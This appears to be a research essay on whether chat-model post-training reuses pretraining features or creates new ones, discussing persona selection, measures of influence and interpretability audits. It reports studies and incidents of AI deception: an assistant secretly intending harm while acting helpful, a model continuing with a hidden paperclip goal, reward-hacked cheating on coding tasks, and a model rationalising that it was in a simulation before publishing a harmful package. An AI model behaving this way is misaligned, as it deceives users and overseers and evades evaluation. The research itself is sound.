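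These predictions overlap because a new latent for refusals could be part of a hidden agent's plan, a restriction on a simulator, or the trigger for a switch. To tell which it is, researchers would have to find out what activates the latent and what it changes.

Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect post-training to reuse abilities the network already has. Networks that start from random weights can learn to play chess better than any human without seeing a human game, so training can create agency without any characters. But post-training starts with a network that can already portray many people pursuing goals, and mostly trains it to hold conversations that such people could have. Adapting this ability should be easier than building a new one from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which adapted vertebrate forelimbs to new purposes instead of adding a second set.

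### If the network inherited the features

If post-training mostly reused old features, the Assistant is one region in a larger space of characters. Context should then be able to move the model towards other regions, as happened when chat models drifted away from the Assistant in therapy-like conversations. Concepts from pretraining should also be enough to describe the Assistant's traits.

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tests a prediction of this kind. He gave the chat version of Olmo 3 7B a hidden system prompt, which told it that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should act helpful, harmless and honest because it had no opportunity to do harm. The model then answered everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier hands over too much change. After filtering out answers with any obvious sign of the prompt, Amram used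 the base model to calculate how probable each remaining answer was under two descriptions of the assistant:

Λ = log P(answer | secretly harmful assistant) − log P(answer | ordinary assistant)

A positive value suggests that the hidden prompt was present. Amram added up the values for 30 answers and compared the totals with those for answers written without the prompt. The answers written with the prompt had the higher total 94 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. When he asked chat models directly which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 48 percent and the model that had written them scored 36 percent.

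The base model therefore seems to have learned how advice from a secretly malicious assistant differs from ordinary advice, even when both look helpful. This is the sort of advance prediction the commenter wanted. However, the description given to the base model nearly repeats the hidden prompt, so both networks may respond to the same words in similar ways, and rewording the description weakened some results. The method also failed to distinguish a secret wish to harm the user from a secret wish for friendship when the chat model wrote only sequences of numbers. Hidden prompts create temporary variants of the Assistant, so the experiment shows that pretraining concepts can describe changes to the character, but not that they fully describe the default one.

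*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probes identify emotion equally well in base models and their chat versions. Post-training rearranged the representations but did not create the underlying information. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network applies it to the Assistant.

Inheritance also doesn't guarantee a good character. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with the goal of making paperclips. That goal is a standard example from discussions of dangerous AI, and they consider it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training encouraged it. The network had apparently filled a gap in the Assistant's character with text about AI from its pretraining data. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the more general concern that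 an assistant built from fragments of many speakers could inherit values its developers never intended.

Even if the Assistant uses inherited machinery, it may no longer resemble its sources. In a discussion under the post, Marks and colleagues and a commenter extended the comparison with forelimbs, which now differ greatly from one another and from the ancestral limb. With enough training, a network could use inherited machinery to write a character unlike anyone in its pretraining text.

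### If post-training created the features

A created feature might only extend the character, like the knowledge of how to call a tool. It might also belong to something other than a character, though not necessarily a hidden agent. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that the statement was true, answered "No", and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to a strong tendency to answer "No" to simple arithmetic questions. They suspect that the network was portraying someone knowledgeable who also treated such questions as tricks. A new feature could produce this tendency without serving any goal.

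Researchers could test a created feature by having the chat model write as the Assistant, as a janitor, and in a document with no speaker. If the feature affects only the Assistant's text and weakens when they steer the model away from the Assistant, it probably extends the character. If it pushes towards the same outcome whoever is speaking, it is a better candidate for something outside the character. Marks and colleagues say there is no good way yet to tell whether new representations extend the Assistant or are learned from scratch, and ask whether the distinction matters. It would matter to developers who hope to make a model safe by improving the Assistant's character, because they might leave features outside the character unchanged.

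Whether a feature came from pretraining or chat tuning doesn't determine how much it affects the model's computation. A latent created by chat tuning and active only on template tokens might do little more than mark the start of a turn, but it could have a large effect if attention carried its information to later tokens. GPT-4o's toxic persona latent came from pretraining, yet steering with it changed the model's behavior on many subjects.

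### Four measures of influence

"Influence" can refer to at least four different quantities, and each requires its own evidence. One is the share of the behavioural gap that identity features close. Let D be the KL divergence between two sets of next-token predictions, and let F be the part of the activation difference that comes from identity features. Adding F to the base model's activations and running them through the chat model's later layers, as Dumas and colleagues did with whole dictionaries, gives

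share = 1 − D(chat, base + F) / D(chat, base)

If the gap is 2.0 and adding F reduces it to 1.5, F's share is 25 percent. To measure the Assistant's identity this way, researchers would have to choose the identity features before the test and compare them with equally large random sets of other features. They would also need prompts whose answers depend on who is speaking, since otherwise changes in layout and tone could account for most of the gap. The shares of different features can overlap, as they did in the test of Gemma's crosscoder, so if F's share is 25 percent, the share of everything else isn't necessarily 75 percent.

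Another measure is the proportion of token and layer combinations at which removing the features changes the output. A 200-token reply from a 40-layer network has 8,000 such combinations. Counting where the features are active could overstate how widely they act, because a feature could be active throughout a reply while the network used it only to choose the opening words. Researchers would have to remove the features at one combination at a time and restore them at the next layer, because the change would otherwise carry forward through the residual stream and make it hard to tell where the network uses the information.

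Researchers can separately measure how removing the identity features changes the chat model's predictions outside the Assistant's turns, such as in user messages, stories and ordinary documents, and compare these with the base model's predictions on the same text. The coin flip in the user's turn shows that post-training can affect text the Assistant doesn't write, but researchers would have to remove the Assistant's features to show that they caused the effect.

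The remaining measure is resistance, or how much steering or further training it takes to displace the Assistant. For steering, Moskvoretskii and colleagues use a scale that allows fair comparisons between networks:

h′ = h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the steering direction and μ is the average size of the steered model's activations at that layer. A value of c = 0.05 means a push of 5 percent of the usual activation size, so c can be compared across networks whose activations differ in size. Researchers could report the value of c at which half the replies no longer come from the Assistant, provided the text stays coherent and random directions of the same size don't have the same effect. For further training, they could report the number of examples needed and whether the Assistant returns after a little ordinary training.

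How well a feature survives further training doesn't determine how many replies it affects. A stock disclaimer about being an AI might survive a lot of further training but affect very few replies. GPT-4o's good conduct affected its answers on many subjects, but training on about 6,000 bad examples displaced much of it.

### Readable features and small counts

Most of the evidence for inheritance comes from features that researchers can interpret. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers may find inherited features more often than created ones because inherited features may be easier to interpret.

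If created features are harder to interpret than inherited ones, researchers could greatly underestimate their share. Suppose a chat model has 900 inherited identity features and 100 created ones, and researchers can interpret 60 percent of the inherited features but only 15 percent of the created ones. They would identify 540 inherited features and 15 created ones, so created features would seem to make up less than 3 percent of the total instead of 10 percent.

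One remedy is to measure where each latent came from and how much effect it has before interpreting it. Methods that compare probabilities also avoid part of the problem. Amram did not have to identify a feature, but he did have to describe the hidden intention in ordinary words, so an intention that nobody thought to describe would go undetected.

The streetlight effect also weakens a practical hope attached to the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues expect that researchers can audit advanced systems by examining their internals, because dangerous traits such as paranoia or resentment should use familiar representations. If the created features are the hard ones to read, an audit could find every trait the Assistant inherited and still miss those features.

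Counts of features can also mislead. Marks and colleagues note that features specific to post-training made up less than 1 percent of the latents studied by Minder and colleagues. They take the existence of such features as evidence that the chat model has learned something new, but don't claim to know how much. The percentage doesn't measure how important these features are, and it depends on how many of the dictionary's latents represent subjects unrelated to identity, such as chemistry or French grammar. The small percentage is therefore weak evidence that features created in post-training matter little, but it isn't evidence that they matter a lot.

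### Whether post-training teaches or elicits

Many AI developers believe that post-training mostly elicits abilities the base model already has. For example, a base model can write good code but often doesn't, because much of the code it was trained on is bad. Post-training makes good code more likely. If this is generally true, post-training should create few features, and the persona selection model should explain most of what a chat model does.

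Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides of whether post-training can add new skills. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data, which suggests that it is hard to add skills through post-training. Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models appeared to learn to solve them from scratch.

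The two findings are compatible. A network that fails to learn one kind of task with a given amount of training may still learn others, and a small model may have more left to learn than a large one. Both findings also concern skills rather than identity. A network could learn chess from scratch while the Assistant remained an inherited character. Training that only elicits existing skills could still create a new self-description.

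The balance may change as developers spend more on post-training. Marks and colleagues expect larger post-training runs to make chat models less like their base models and to create more opportunities for new agency to emerge. But they also report that the persona selection model did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. This is an informal impression, formed without measurement, by people who find the theory useful.

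*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that post-training consistently makes models behave less like humans, and that the gap between a base model and its post-trained version is larger in newer models. However, newer base models have also become more human-like, so the larger gap may partly reflect better base models rather than more new features. Selecting a single character would also make a model less similar to humans, because a patient expert who answers every question carefully is a recognisable human type but behaves unlike most people.

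Newer base models are trained partly on text by and about earlier assistants. A comparison could therefore correctly classify a feature as inherited from pretraining even though it traces back to an earlier assistant's post-training rather than to a human or fictional character.

### Heavier reinforcement learning

Two critical essays accept much of the persona selection model but doubt that it will apply after extensive reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for successful attempts.

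*RL creates split personas* argues that such training teaches a model to adopt whichever character earns the reward in a given context. If some coding tasks reward cheating, the model becomes more inclined to cheat in general, and especially on tasks of that kind. Other training removes much of the general tendency but leaves part of the task-specific one. The model could then behave well in ordinary conversation and cheat on a complicated programming task.

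The essay illustrates this with an incident that Anthropic reported, in which Claude Mythos 5 accidentally had access to the real internet during a security evaluation. In its reasoning, the model recognised that publishing a harmful software package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation because the authorities certifying its connections, though genuine, were unfamiliar to it. If training had only ever rewarded believing that such settings were simulated, that belief would be useful for the character who handles them.

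This account of the likely cause rests on argument rather than experiment. The essay also considers a competing account, in which a single character learns to infer what the grader wants, and leaves open that both could be right. A split character would use old directions in new contexts, much like the router, so model diffing that averages over ordinary chatbot conversations could miss it. Researchers would need to compare the models on long programming tasks, including ones where cheating is rewarded.

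*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* considers future AI systems far more capable than people. Pretraining text contains no real examples of such a system, so the essay argues that training would have to extend the Assistant beyond any character the network has learned. The extended Assistant might not keep the values humans would want. One commenter replied that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. Another expected most of the motives that developers strengthen throughout post-training to persist as the system became more capable. That commenter thought this could go badly if developers had rewarded a character that only appeared to care about doing good.

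The essay also describes how a character could matter a great deal while taking up little of the computation. A simple reasoning procedure produces an answer, looks for a different one, repeats this several times and chooses the best. Most of that machinery does not depend on the character, but the character affects which answers the network proposes and which one it chooses. The essay imagines a robot controlled by Claude trying to make coffee with a baby in its way. A friendly character would not propose kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it came up. Removing the Assistant's features might leave nearly all of the planning intact and still change what the robot does.
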